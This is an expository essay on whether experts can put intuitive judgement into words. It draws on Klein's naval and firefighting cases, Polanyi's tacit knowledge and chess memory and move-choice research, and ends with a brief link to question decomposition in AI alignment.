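# Can experts put their intuition into words? The evidence from research on expertise

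## Intuition, tacit knowledge and four ways to put a skill into words

In research on expertise, intuition means a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that prompted it. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was the air-defence officer of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester near the end of the 1991 Gulf War. He saw a new blip on his radar and believed within seconds that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, although American A-6 aircraft of about the same size and speed had been flying over the same coast. He was right, and his ship shot the missile down, but he could not say how he had known. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed him two years later and reports in *Sources of power* (1998) that Riley had come to attribute it to extrasensory perception.

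Psychologists have collected many judgements of this kind from experts such as chess masters, nurses and fire commanders, but they disagree about what the judgements are based on. An expert's quick verdict may rest on reasons that a patient questioner could draw out, or on a great many patterns learned from experience, which no list of questions could fully capture. The answer matters to anyone who wants to train a beginner, write a manual or build a program that does an expert's job.

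### Intuition as recognition

The most widely used account of intuition comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) imagines a friend asking an expert cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rules and goes by experience. In Simon's view, she has just described how expertise works. The situation provides a cue, the cue gives her access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer.

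He compares this to recognising a friend. We know the face immediately and are aware of recognising it, but we have no access to how we did so. We do not know which features we used, and we could not describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

Simon did not think this made the process mysterious. He modelled it with if–then pairs, called productions, that each link a set of conditions to an action. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, for example, a diagnosis comes to mind, which reminds her of what she knows about treatment. A large enough collection of such pairs works like an encyclopedia with a good index, and a computer can run it. So on Simon's account, an expert may be unable to state knowledge that someone else could write as code.

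An intuition can fit the definition and still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt the definition only for *skilled* intuition, and they set conditions on how regular the expert's surroundings are and how much chance the expert has had to learn them. A hunch with no skill behind it can feel the same to the person who has it.

### Polanyi: knowing more than we can tell

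Thirty years before Simon's article, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge around people's inability to explain what they know. His best-known sentence is that we can know more than we can tell. Knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, state is usually called tacit knowledge.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from cycling and swimming. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of the thing we attend to, such as the ride or a person's face. We have only subsidiary awareness of the muscle movements or facial features that make it up, which we rely on in order to attend to the whole. He thought the two kinds of awareness were mutually exclusive. Someone who turns her full attention to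 the movements of her legs will wobble, and someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find that it gradually loses its meaning.

This is a good argument that people cannot inspect a skill while they are exercising it, but a much weaker one that they cannot report on it an hour later, or that nobody else can find out what they were relying on. Polanyi recognised this. He granted that motion studies, in which an observer breaks a skilled movement into parts, can identify some of the acts involved and may help in training. But he replied that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that the studies are always incomplete because a learner who has mastered every part still has to find the knack of putting them together.

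He also described an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary that separates what people know from what they can say. They flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they picked out the wrong ones, although the experimenters knew which syllables they were.

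### What it means to say that a skill can be articulated

The subjects in that experiment could not tell what they knew, but the experimenters could, so it is unclear whether to call the knowledge tellable. *tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on Polanyi, argues that what counts as tacit depends on what one means by "telling". Much argument about expert intuition goes wrong here, because at least four different things can pass for putting a skill into words.

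An *unprompted report*, which demands the most of the expert, is what she says when somebody asks how she made the judgement. An *elicited report* is what she says when a trained interviewer takes her back through specific past cases and probes what she saw and expected. In an *outside reconstruction*, an investigator works out the cues from her behaviour or from data, without using her account. In a *transfer test*, someone gives the stated cues or rules to a beginner or a program and measures how close the resulting performance comes to the expert's.

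Suppose your sister rings, says hello, and you can tell that she is tired. If she asks how you know, you will probably say that she just sounds tired, so your unprompted report fails to explain the skill. An interviewer might get further by asking you to compare tonight's call with last week's, and you might then recall that she paused before answering and didn't respond to a joke. An investigator who did not trust your memory could record fifty calls, measure the pauses and the pitch of her voice, and test which of these predicted your judgments.

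For the transfer test, suppose that your sister notes after each call whether she really was tired, and that you were right in 45 of the 50. A stranger listening to the recordings gets 25 right, which is no better than tossing a coin. A comparable stranger who has your list of cues gets 35. The share of your advantage that the list carries is then

(35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.5,

or half. (The numbers are invented.) It would be odd to ask after this whether your skill "can be put into words". Half of it can, for this listener, with this list.

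Whether an instruction works depends partly on what the listener brings to it. Polanyi argued that a teacher who relies on the pupil's intelligent effort to carry out an instruction has not fully defined what the pupil is to do. The pupil has to bridge the gap, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. A stranger who reads "her voice goes flat" already knows what a flat voice sounds like, but a program lacks that knowledge unless somebody has supplied it. A human beginner's success is therefore weaker evidence that the words fully describe the skill than a program's success would be.

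Kahneman and Klein use similar everyday cases, such as a small child who can tell that an animal is a dog and not a cat but cannot say how. They hold that the valid cues behind a skilled judgement must be specifiable in principle, even when the person using them does not know what they are. An outsider could therefore work out the cues in principle, but this leaves open how long the description would be and whether anyone could learn from it.

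Riley's missile shows how much the four can differ in a single case. Unprompted, he attributed his judgment to ESP. In 1993 Klein ran a workshop on interviewing methods, with naval officers as practice subjects. Riley was still puzzled by the incident and suggested that they work on it. When the interviewers pressed him about the first few seconds, he said the track had seemed to accelerate as it came off the coast, whereas the A-6s flew at a constant speed.

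This elicited report was specific and sincere, but wrong. The recording showed a constant speed throughout. The radar swept about once every four seconds, and judging acceleration takes at least three sweeps, but Riley had made up his mind by the second sweep.

Rob Ellis, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, then tried to work out what could have caused the impression. The Silkworm flew at about 1,000 feet and the A-6s at 2,000 to 3,000. Ground clutter would hide a low track from the ship's radar for longer, so the missile's first blip would appear farther out to sea than an aircraft's. To someone used to A-6s, the missile would seem to have covered the distance from the coast extraordinarily fast. Ellis suggested that Riley had responded to a difference in height but experienced it as a difference in speed.

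The explanation is ingenious, but it is a hypothesis fitted to one event after the fact. Riley had reckoned that night that the Iraqi missile crews would soon lose their launch site and had good reason to fire while they could, and perhaps an hour before the attack he had warned his men to expect it. Some of his certainty may have come from that. A transfer test would provide better evidence than further interviews. Researchers would tell new operators to watch how far offshore a track first appears, show them recordings of both kinds, and count how often they are right.

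### Compressed reasoning or a store of patterns

There are two main hypotheses about what the expert is doing in those few seconds. The first is that fast judgement is compressed reasoning. The expert once worked through the steps slowly, or learned them from someone who had, and practice has made them so quick that she no longer notices them. If so, she still goes through the steps and will be able to recall them when asked the right questions.

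Klein (2011), in *Insight*, describes a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. The firefighter recounted a routine kitchen fire at the back of a house, into which he had sent his crew with a hose. Klein asked why he had not kept them outside and sprayed water through a back window. He readily explained that water from outside pushes the fire deeper into the house, while a crew inside can drive it out, but that he would attack from outside if another house were close enough to catch fire. Although he had denied making decisions, he could give a reason for this one and say when it would not apply. But he may have learned the justification in training and repeated it when asked, so his answer does not show that he used this reasoning when he chose.

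According to the rival hypothesis, the expert judges by recognising patterns, so there are no steps to recover. Years of practice with feedback have given her a *pattern store*, which is all the patterns she has learned and the responses linked to them. (In chess, many of these patterns are chunks, clusters of pieces that a player recognises as one unit.) When a new case resembles some of the stored patterns, the response comes to mind. If she explains herself afterwards, she is reasoning anew about a judgement she has already made, and her explanation may be mistaken, as Riley's was.

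One of Klein's best-known cases can be read either way. A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, and the floor where they had been standing then collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He credited a sixth sense. Under close questioning, he reported that the water had had little effect, that the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and that the fire was strangely quiet. If his intuition was compressed reasoning, he used these facts as premises and concluded that this was not the fire he had taken it for. If it drew on a store of patterns, the scene failed to match the kitchen fires he remembered, the mismatch made him uneasy, and he formed the argument about heat and noise only in the interview. Klein leans towards the pattern view, and thinks that experience had changed how the lieutenant saw the scene without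 giving him particular facts to reason from. The interview recovered the cues, but it cannot show by itself whether he had reasoned from them.

A judgement that feels like a single impression may still draw on separate cues, so asking experts how it felt doesn't help much either. Chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks into male and female at around a thousand an hour, often say that they just see the answer. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that they are using separate cues, and his best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes. This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. Applying this to chick sexing is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Even if Horsey is right,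 it follows only that the impression has parts, and recognising a pattern of parts is very different from reasoning through an argument.

A mixed case, which may turn out to be the common one, lies between the two hypotheses: each pattern can be stated, but there are too many to list. Simon's productions fit this case, since each is a plain if–then sentence. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Dictating them at two minutes each would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours, or very roughly one to two working years. This would be tedious but possible, and the number of patterns may not be the biggest obstacle. If recognition needs a cue, the master can recall many of her patterns only when she sees a position that brings them to mind, so an interviewer would have to supply positions as well as questions.

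The hypotheses make different predictions about transfer. If fast judgement is compressed reasoning, a modest set of well-chosen reasons should bring a beginner, or a program, most of the way to the expert's level. In the mixed case, each added pattern should help a little, and adding more should keep helping for a very long time. If the stored patterns cannot be put into sentences at all, a written list should leave the learner well below the expert's level however long it grows, and only practice on real cases should close the gap.

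### Why AI alignment researchers ask

The question also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some proposals for supervising AI rely on *question decomposition*, which means splitting a hard question into subquestions, answering those separately and combining the answers. The idealised version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies, forming a tree. Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* credits the idea to Paul Christiano and connects it with a proposal called iterated amplification. Such schemes succeed only if the tree can reach the knowledge that the question needs, and researchers dispute whether it can reach what an expert knows by intuition. For example, the tree could work out whether the lieutenant's crew should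 stay in the house only if somebody in it thought to ask about a basement.

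## Memory experiments with chess players

Chess is better suited than most skills to the search for a store of patterns in experts' memory, because ratings measure a player's strength precisely, many thousands of games are in print, and anyone can describe a position exactly by naming the pieces and their squares. On the Elo scale, the international rating system, a class A player (a good club player) has between 1800 and 2000 points, an expert between 2000 and 2200, and a master between 2200 and 2400. Grandmasters usually have more than 2500.

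In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what sets the strongest chess players apart. He found that they remembered far more of a position after a brief look than weaker players did, but he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked.

### De Groot's recall task

De Groot showed his subjects an unfamiliar position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that the grandmaster in the study placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest subject, a player of about class A strength, barely reached 50 per cent.

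To test whether grandmasters simply have better memories, researchers put the same pieces on random squares, and the masters' advantage almost disappeared. So masters remember chess positions very well, but their short-term memory in general seems to be ordinary. Experts in Go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball also recall meaningful material from their own field better than novices do.

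The advantage appears very quickly. Gobet cites an experiment in which masters saw a 26-piece position for one second and correctly replaced about 70 per cent of the pieces, or about 18. They can hardly have worked out where each of those pieces stood in that time.

### Three players and two tasks

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to identify the familiar groups of pieces that masters may see in a position. They doubted that players could describe these groups, because perception of the board is so rapid and probably closed to introspection. They instead inferred the groups from the timing of the players' hand movements.

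Chase and Simon tested a master, a class A player and a beginner. The positions came from 20 published games. Half were middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and half were endgames with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon made eight more positions by scattering pieces at random.

In the copying task, the player had a chess position to his left and an empty board in front of him. He copied the position as fast as he could, looking back at it as often as he liked, while a video camera recorded his glances and moves. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, and that the pieces he places between one glance and the next therefore belong together. The time between placing two such pieces rarely exceeded two seconds. When the player looked back before placing the next piece, the time averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 seconds for the beginner.

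In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon had no glances to count, so they used the two-second figure from the copying task. They treated successive pieces placed within two seconds of each other as part of the same chunk, and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

They also checked whether this rule was arbitrary. For each pair of pieces a player placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs placed in quick succession had far more of these relations than chance would produce, while pairs separated by a long pause were much like random pairs. The pattern of relations was also very similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.89 between pieces placed from a single glance and pieces placed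 less than two seconds apart in recall.

It is reasonable to think that the pauses mark real divisions in memory. Chase and Simon saw players grab several pawns at once and set them down in a row, which could also explain the pauses. But Chase and Simon report that the results stayed the same when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them on a diagram.

The recall results for positions from real games, after one five-second look, were as follows.

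| Chase and Simon's recall task | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-game pieces right (of about 25) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame pieces right (of about 13) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Average pieces per chunk, middle game | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Chunks per middle-game position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On the random boards all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference.

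The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 that de Groot's best subjects had managed. Chase and Simon blamed the positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of these. On nine new positions from a puzzle book, none of them in mid-exchange, he got 81 per cent right, against 49 per cent for the class A player and 33 per cent for the beginner. He recognised the actual game in four of the nine, always within a second. But his advantage did not come from remembering particular games, since he scored 83 per cent on those four and 79 per cent on the rest.

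These findings come from only one player at each level of skill, so any peculiarity of the master could be mistaken for a trait of masters in general. Gobet and Clarkson point out in *Chunks in expert memory* that he was also in his forties and out of practice.

### How a few chunks can cover a board

Chase and Simon's explanation, which became known as the chunking theory, was that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single items. If short-term memory holds five items, a beginner who stores single pieces can rebuild five of them, while a master who stores chunks of four or five pieces can rebuild 20 to 25, which is most or all of a middle-game position. On a random board, the master finds hardly any familiar groups and has to store single pieces like everyone else.

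According to the theory, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label leads to the list of pieces in long-term memory. The player finds the label through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on the position, such as whether there is a white pawn on g2. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds, but learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. In five seconds, a master therefore has time to use patterns he already knows, but not to learn new ones.

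This count is right only if the chunks contain four or five pieces. Chase and Simon got that number by dividing the 20 or more pieces that masters can remember by the five chunks they seem able to hold, but the chunks they measured were only about half that size. The master also recalled more chunks than the other two players, which Chase and Simon had not expected. They suggested that he might have linked chunks into larger wholes or filled some of the gaps from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

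A player who knows only where pieces tend to go can reconstruct much of a position. Chase and Simon cite de Groot's finding that someone who sets out an "average" master position, without seeing the board, will get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right. Their class A player, who had seen the boards, scored 34 per cent in the main test. But this general knowledge cannot explain most of what masters do. According to Gobet, de Groot later showed that masters' advantage comes from recognising specific formations.

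The master produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces over 14 positions, and 60 of them belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, and clusters of pieces of one colour, such as a pair of rooks defending each other.

### How many patterns a master stores

Simon and Gilmartin estimated how many patterns strong players store in memory, using a program called MAPP. The program stored patterns in a discrimination net, recognised them in a new position and rebuilt the board from their labels. It recalled more than a class A player but less than a master, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. From these results, Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated that matching a grandmaster would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later writers usually give the figure as 50,000. Simon and Chase remarked that a competent English speaker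 knows about as many words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

This kind of extrapolation magnifies small errors. In a later simulation, reported in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that recall rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns, so every tenfold increase in patterns added the same number of percentage points. If a tenfold increase added 20 points (an invented figure), misjudging a master's recall by 10 points would change the estimated number of patterns by a factor of √10, or about three. Gobet and Simon call 50,000 an order-of-magnitude estimate.

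The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimate of how many chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, a master needs was far too high. He argued that a chunk might record the pieces' positions relative to one another but not the exact squares they occupy. The same chunk could then represent a group in either colour, or one shifted by a few squares, so a master might need only about 2,500 chunks.

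A castled king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is arranged much like a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2, at the other end of the same row. If chunks record only the relations between pieces, one chunk can cover both arrangements, but if they record the specific squares, the master needs two.

Gobet and Simon tested this by reflecting positions from the games of masters and grandmasters. Reflecting the board from left to right preserves every attack and defence but moves the pieces to other squares. Reflecting it from top to bottom puts White's set-up on Black's side and Black's on White's. Twenty-five players (5 masters, 11 experts and 9 class A players) looked at each position for five seconds. Some positions were unaltered, and others were reflected in one direction or both. When the experimenters questioned the players afterwards, none seemed to have noticed the reflections.

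Left–right reflection made the positions harder to remember, whether or not they were also reflected top to bottom. It lowered the masters' scores from 77 to 63 per cent, the experts' from 50 to 39 and the class A players' from about 35 to 28. Top–bottom reflection on its own made no reliable difference. Gobet and Simon also ran the test on a program that had learned from several thousand grandmaster positions and stored every pattern with the exact squares it occupied. Left–right reflection lowered the program's score by 11.4 percentage points and the human players' scores by 10.3.

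The likely reason is that most players castle on the king's side, which is on White's right. A left–right reflection moves the kings to the other side, where Gobet and Simon found them in only about 8 per cent of real games. The patterns around the king are then unfamiliar, even though each piece has the same neighbours.

Experiments by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma support the idea that chess players remember pieces better on squares where they are used to seeing them. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players remembered the moved quarters badly. When he combined quarters from four different games, keeping each in its original corner, they remembered the hybrid about as well as a real position. The hybrid made no sense as a whole, but its pieces were on familiar squares.

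These results are strong evidence against the idea that chunks ignore location, but they do not show how many chunks a player has. The masters still recalled 63 per cent of the reflected positions, which is more than the experts recalled of normal ones. Patterns tied to exact squares can explain this too, since the program used only such patterns and its recall fell about as much as the players' did. But masters may also have more general patterns. Gobet and Simon think they surely do, and give the example of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. They suggest that specific patterns are faster to recognise.

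### Several boards, random boards and larger chunks

A more serious problem for the chunking theory was where the master keeps a position after seeing it. If storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes eight seconds, a master who sees the board for only five must be relying on short-term memory, and any demanding task that follows should erase the position. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board and gave some of them other tasks during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced recall only slightly.

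Strong players can recall about four or five positions with reasonable accuracy when they see them one after another for a few seconds each. Five middle-game boards hold about 125 pieces, which would make 25 chunks of five pieces, far too many for short-term memory. One player, whom Gobet and Simon trained to associate each position with the name of a famous player, recalled up to nine boards with more than 70 per cent accuracy and replaced as many as 160 pieces.

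Gobet and Simon responded with template theory, which adds a larger kind of pattern to the original account. A template is a chunk that has grown through frequent use until it describes a whole type of position, such as one arising from a well-known opening. It has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, and slots for the details that vary from game to game. Building a template takes perhaps hours, but a player who has one can fill a slot in about a second. If he fills four slots with three pieces each, he has about 24 pieces under a single label. To remember five boards, he needs only five templates with their slots filled.

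Because the filled slots are part of long-term memory, they can survive an interruption. If players hold some boards in short-term memory and others in long-term memory, the theory also fits Gobet and Simon's observation that players recall the first and last of several boards best.

Gobet and Simon reviewed a dozen experiments with short viewing times and found that stronger players usually remembered random boards slightly better than weaker players. After five seconds, masters placed an average of 5.5 pieces correctly and the weakest players 2.6. Textbooks have long repeated Chase and Simon's finding that masters have no advantage on random boards, but most of the experiments were too small for such a difference to reach statistical significance. Both chunking theory and template theory predict a small advantage, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of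 them by chance even on a random board.

Template theory also predicts, unlike the original theory, that masters should place some very large groups of pieces without pausing. Chase and Simon's master had not done so, but Gobet and Simon (1998) point out in *Expert Chess Memory* that he was using real pieces and could hold only a limited number in his hand. When they repeated the experiment with a computer mouse, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

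That comparison involved different players as well as different equipment, so Gobet and Clarkson tested the same 12 people (four masters, four club players and four novices) with both a real board and a computer. The masters' largest chunks in the recall task averaged 7.5 pieces with the real board and 14.8 on the computer. On the computer, players recalled fewer than three chunks per position on average, which fits template theory's limit of three chunks in visual short-term memory.

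A run of pieces placed without a pause is not always a stored pattern. In the same data, the novices' largest chunks on the computer averaged 6.3 pieces, although novices got only 17 per cent of the pieces right, or about four out of 25. Many of the pieces in these chunks must have been in the wrong place, since Gobet and Clarkson counted wrong placements along with right ones, and they acknowledged that some were guesses. Some of the masters' very large chunks may contain guesses too, though this is less of a worry because masters got 70 per cent of the pieces right.

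Template theory predicts that the largest chunks should be smaller in reflected positions, because those positions should match fewer templates. The mirror-image experiment supported this prediction only weakly. The largest chunks averaged 7.0 to 7.2 pieces in positions reflected left to right and 7.5 to 7.7 in the other positions. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

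### Holding's objections, and long-term working memory

Holding objected to much more than the number of chunks. In his theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), masters remember a position by its gist, as a variation on a prototype or a set of common themes, and much of what they know is verbal. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply to his criticisms one by one. They concede that Chase and Simon assumed chunks were smaller, and storage in long-term memory slower, than they are. Templates are meant to correct both errors.

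They reject Holding's claim about verbal knowledge, on good evidence. In experiments by Trevor Robbins and colleagues, players did a second task while they looked at a position. A task that occupied only their speech barely affected recall, but one that occupied their visual and spatial memory cut it by more than two thirds. Holding's idea of prototypes is harder to dismiss, because masters do describe positions in terms of openings and plans, and players recall more when given such a description before they see the board. Template theory has in effect adopted the idea, since a template is a prototype with particular pieces attached.

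Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different solution to the problem of fast storage. Chase and Ericsson had earlier attributed expert memory for strings of digits to *retrieval structures*, frameworks in long-term memory with ready-made places for new information. Ericsson and Kintsch extended this account into a broader theory, long-term working memory, and applied it to chess and other skills. A chess master's retrieval structure would be something like a mental board with 64 squares, onto which he could put pieces directly.

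The best direct evidence for it comes from a single player. Ericsson and William Oliver asked him to memorise a 40-move game without seeing a board. When they named squares at random, he could say what stood on each in about two seconds, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Gobet replies that templates could explain this equally well, since the player learned a real game. A test with random positions might have settled the question, but Ericsson and Oliver did not run one.

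Random positions are also the main difficulty for the theory. If a master can put pieces straight onto a mental board, he should do well even when they don't form familiar groups. But even after a full minute with a random board, the masters in one of Gobet and Simon's experiments replaced only about 17 of 26 pieces. Speed is another problem. To take in a full board of 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would have to store one every 160 milliseconds, while the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item.

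Gobet considers another interpretation of the theory, in which the master stores whole patterns in his framework instead of single pieces. This interpretation fits the results much better, but only because recognised patterns now account for most of the master's recall, as they do in the chunking theory.

Gobet finds that template theory explains the evidence best. He helped create that theory, and before he could test Holding's theory and Ericsson and Kintsch's, he had to fill in many details they had left open. But he and Simon turned their own theory into a program, so others can see exactly what it predicts. In all the theories, masters draw on a very large body of chess knowledge, and the theories differ mainly in the form in which masters store it.

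### From remembering positions to choosing moves

When masters described afterwards how they had seen a position, they talked about the type of opening and the main plans, but almost never about these patterns, the clusters of pieces that defend or attack each other. According to Gobet and Simon's review of chunking research, the clusters may be so obvious to masters that they are not conscious of them, or masters may have no names for them. In either case, an unprompted report would leave out the patterns that the timing of their hand movements had revealed.

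But the patterns are easy to state once someone has found them. In the program Gobet and Simon used for the mirror-image experiment, a typical chunk is a king on g1, a knight on f3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Anyone who knows the names of the squares can learn that in under a minute. If masters' knowledge consisted of such chunks, it would be the mixed case, in which each pattern can be stated in a sentence and the difficulty is how many there are.

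A player who knows where the pieces are still has to decide what to do, and Chase and Simon supposed that each pattern also brings a move or a plan to mind. In several positions from the French Defence, for example, masters see at once that White's bishop should take the pawn on h7. A full description of the pattern store would have to include these responses, but a player can rebuild a board perfectly without revealing any of them. The responses may also be much more general than the patterns. Gobet and Simon point out that many different arrangements of pieces on specific squares might all suggest an attack on the king.

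Recall also does not show how a player learned a pattern. Chase and Simon believed that masters now perceive at a glance what they once had to work out by "slow, conscious deductive reasoning". If so, a master might still be able to reconstruct the reasons for some of his patterns. But the experiment compared three people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as he learned, so it cannot show that perception comes to replace reasoning.

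Some evidence also suggests that players can become much stronger without a similar improvement in their memory for positions. Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart. Over that time the player's rating rose from about 1600 Elo points, the level of an ordinary club player, to more than 2400, the level of a very strong master. His recall of positions was close to perfect at the start and perfect at the end. Since his recall had almost no room to improve, the test could not have measured most of what he learned. His chunks did become larger and fewer, as the chunking theory predicts, but this change was very small compared with a gain of 800 points.

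Holding and Reynolds separated memory for positions from skill at choosing moves more directly. They showed random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200 and asked them to recall each position and find the best move. Stronger players remembered no more than weaker ones, but they searched for a move more effectively. This is surprising if players choose moves by recognising patterns on the board, because random positions contain few familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon answer that a player who looks ahead imagines new positions, and familiar patterns may appear in these even if the starting position has none. A test of memory for the starting position could not confirm this possibility, so researchers have to study players while they are choosing a move.

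## How chess players choose a move: recognition and search

A chess player chooses a move partly by recognition and partly by search, which means playing through variations (sequences of moves and replies) in her head. Search is much easier to report. A player can say "if I take the knight he takes back, and then my bishop is undefended" while she is thinking it, but if a move just occurred to her, she may have nothing to add. So what strong players say should reveal much of their skill if they win by calculating more, but it could leave out most of that skill if they win because better moves occur to them.

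### De Groot's think-aloud records

Between 1938 and 1943 de Groot, then a psychology student and an active international player, gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he writes that he had expected masters to calculate deeper than weaker players, but they did not.

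For one position he compared five grandmasters with five experts. A half-move is one turn by one player.

| Average in de Groot's position A | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest variation, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the win. But counting moves or measuring depth of search would not have reliably distinguished the grandmasters' transcripts from the experts'. De Groot thought the grandmasters saw at once what the position was about and so calculated the variations that mattered. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), repeats de Groot's claim that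 Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot compared only ten players on one position, and their search depth varied widely. The grandmasters' deepest variations ran from 5 to 10 half-moves and the experts' from 3 to 10, so he could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. Later researchers did find that stronger players search somewhat deeper, but the difference is a fraction of a half-move, which seems too small to explain why they win.

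The transcripts also show that players usually look at a move briefly, try others, and then come back to calculate the same variation further, rather than examining each move thoroughly before going on to the next. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever, for instance, kept returning to one rook move. He considered it when he first looked over the position, tried it out over a few moves, investigated it more seriously, and finally set out to prove that it was best.

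De Groot's explanation is that a player demands stronger proof the longer she thinks. Early on, one bad-looking line is enough to make her drop a move, because a full analysis would be wasted if she found a better one. Another master, Lodewijk Prins, set aside a promising capture, saying he wouldn't have to work out all its variations if a different bishop move proved stronger.

Even when a player has finished deliberating, the argument for a move nearly always has gaps. De Groot found that players closed them with a feeling or a hunch, which he called an intuitive completion of the argument. The part of the choice that players can report therefore depends on recognition, which they report badly, both for the moves to examine and for the judgement that a line is good enough to stop.

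De Groot saw nothing magical in players' intuition, which he thought drew on experience they were aware of to varying degrees. At one extreme, a player knows that a certain move is correct in a certain position because opening theory recommends it. Further along, she knows that a method works in positions of this type but cannot specify which features made her think of it. One of de Groot's experts said only that now and then he felt like playing "such a move in such a position". At the other extreme, the player does not know that experience is guiding her. De Groot added that a link in memory may once have been conscious and become automatic, or may never have been conscious. An interviewer could hope to recover the first kind of link, but there may be nothing to recover of the second.

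Players of the same strength also differed in how much they could say. Euwe organised his thinking into explicit plans, and thinking aloud bothered him less than it bothered the others. The grandmaster Salo Flohr struggled with it, and Alekhine talked easily but gave little more than a summary. According to de Groot, one master may be able to state a method that another knows intuitively, and both will use it when the position calls for it. If he is right, much of what a particular master can't say can still be put into words, and the best way to learn it may be to ask a different master.

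### Taking away the time

If strong players choose moves mainly by recognition, they should play almost as well when they have no time to calculate. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared ordinary games, at about 120 seconds a move, with speed chess at about 5 seconds a move. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the masters in that study kept up the quality of their moves in speed chess, while class B players (rated 1600 to 1800) did not. But two grandmasters had judged the quality of the moves, and Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later objected that these judgments did not distinguish masters from class B players even in the ordinary games. If the judgments missed a gap of at least 400 Elo points, they could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play as well.

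Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analysed results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Across three samples, blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

This correlation is high, but it only measures how players stand relative to one another. If everybody played 300 points worse at blitz (an invented figure), their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Burns also predicted that having less time to search would narrow the gaps between players, especially weaker ones, and his data supported this too. So search must account for some of the gaps.

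Players can still calculate in blitz. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, analysed how long players spent on their moves and where they blundered. According to Chassy and colleagues' summary, stronger players searched more than weaker ones even in five-minute games, and sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on a single move. Some of Burns's 81 per cent may therefore reflect fast calculation.

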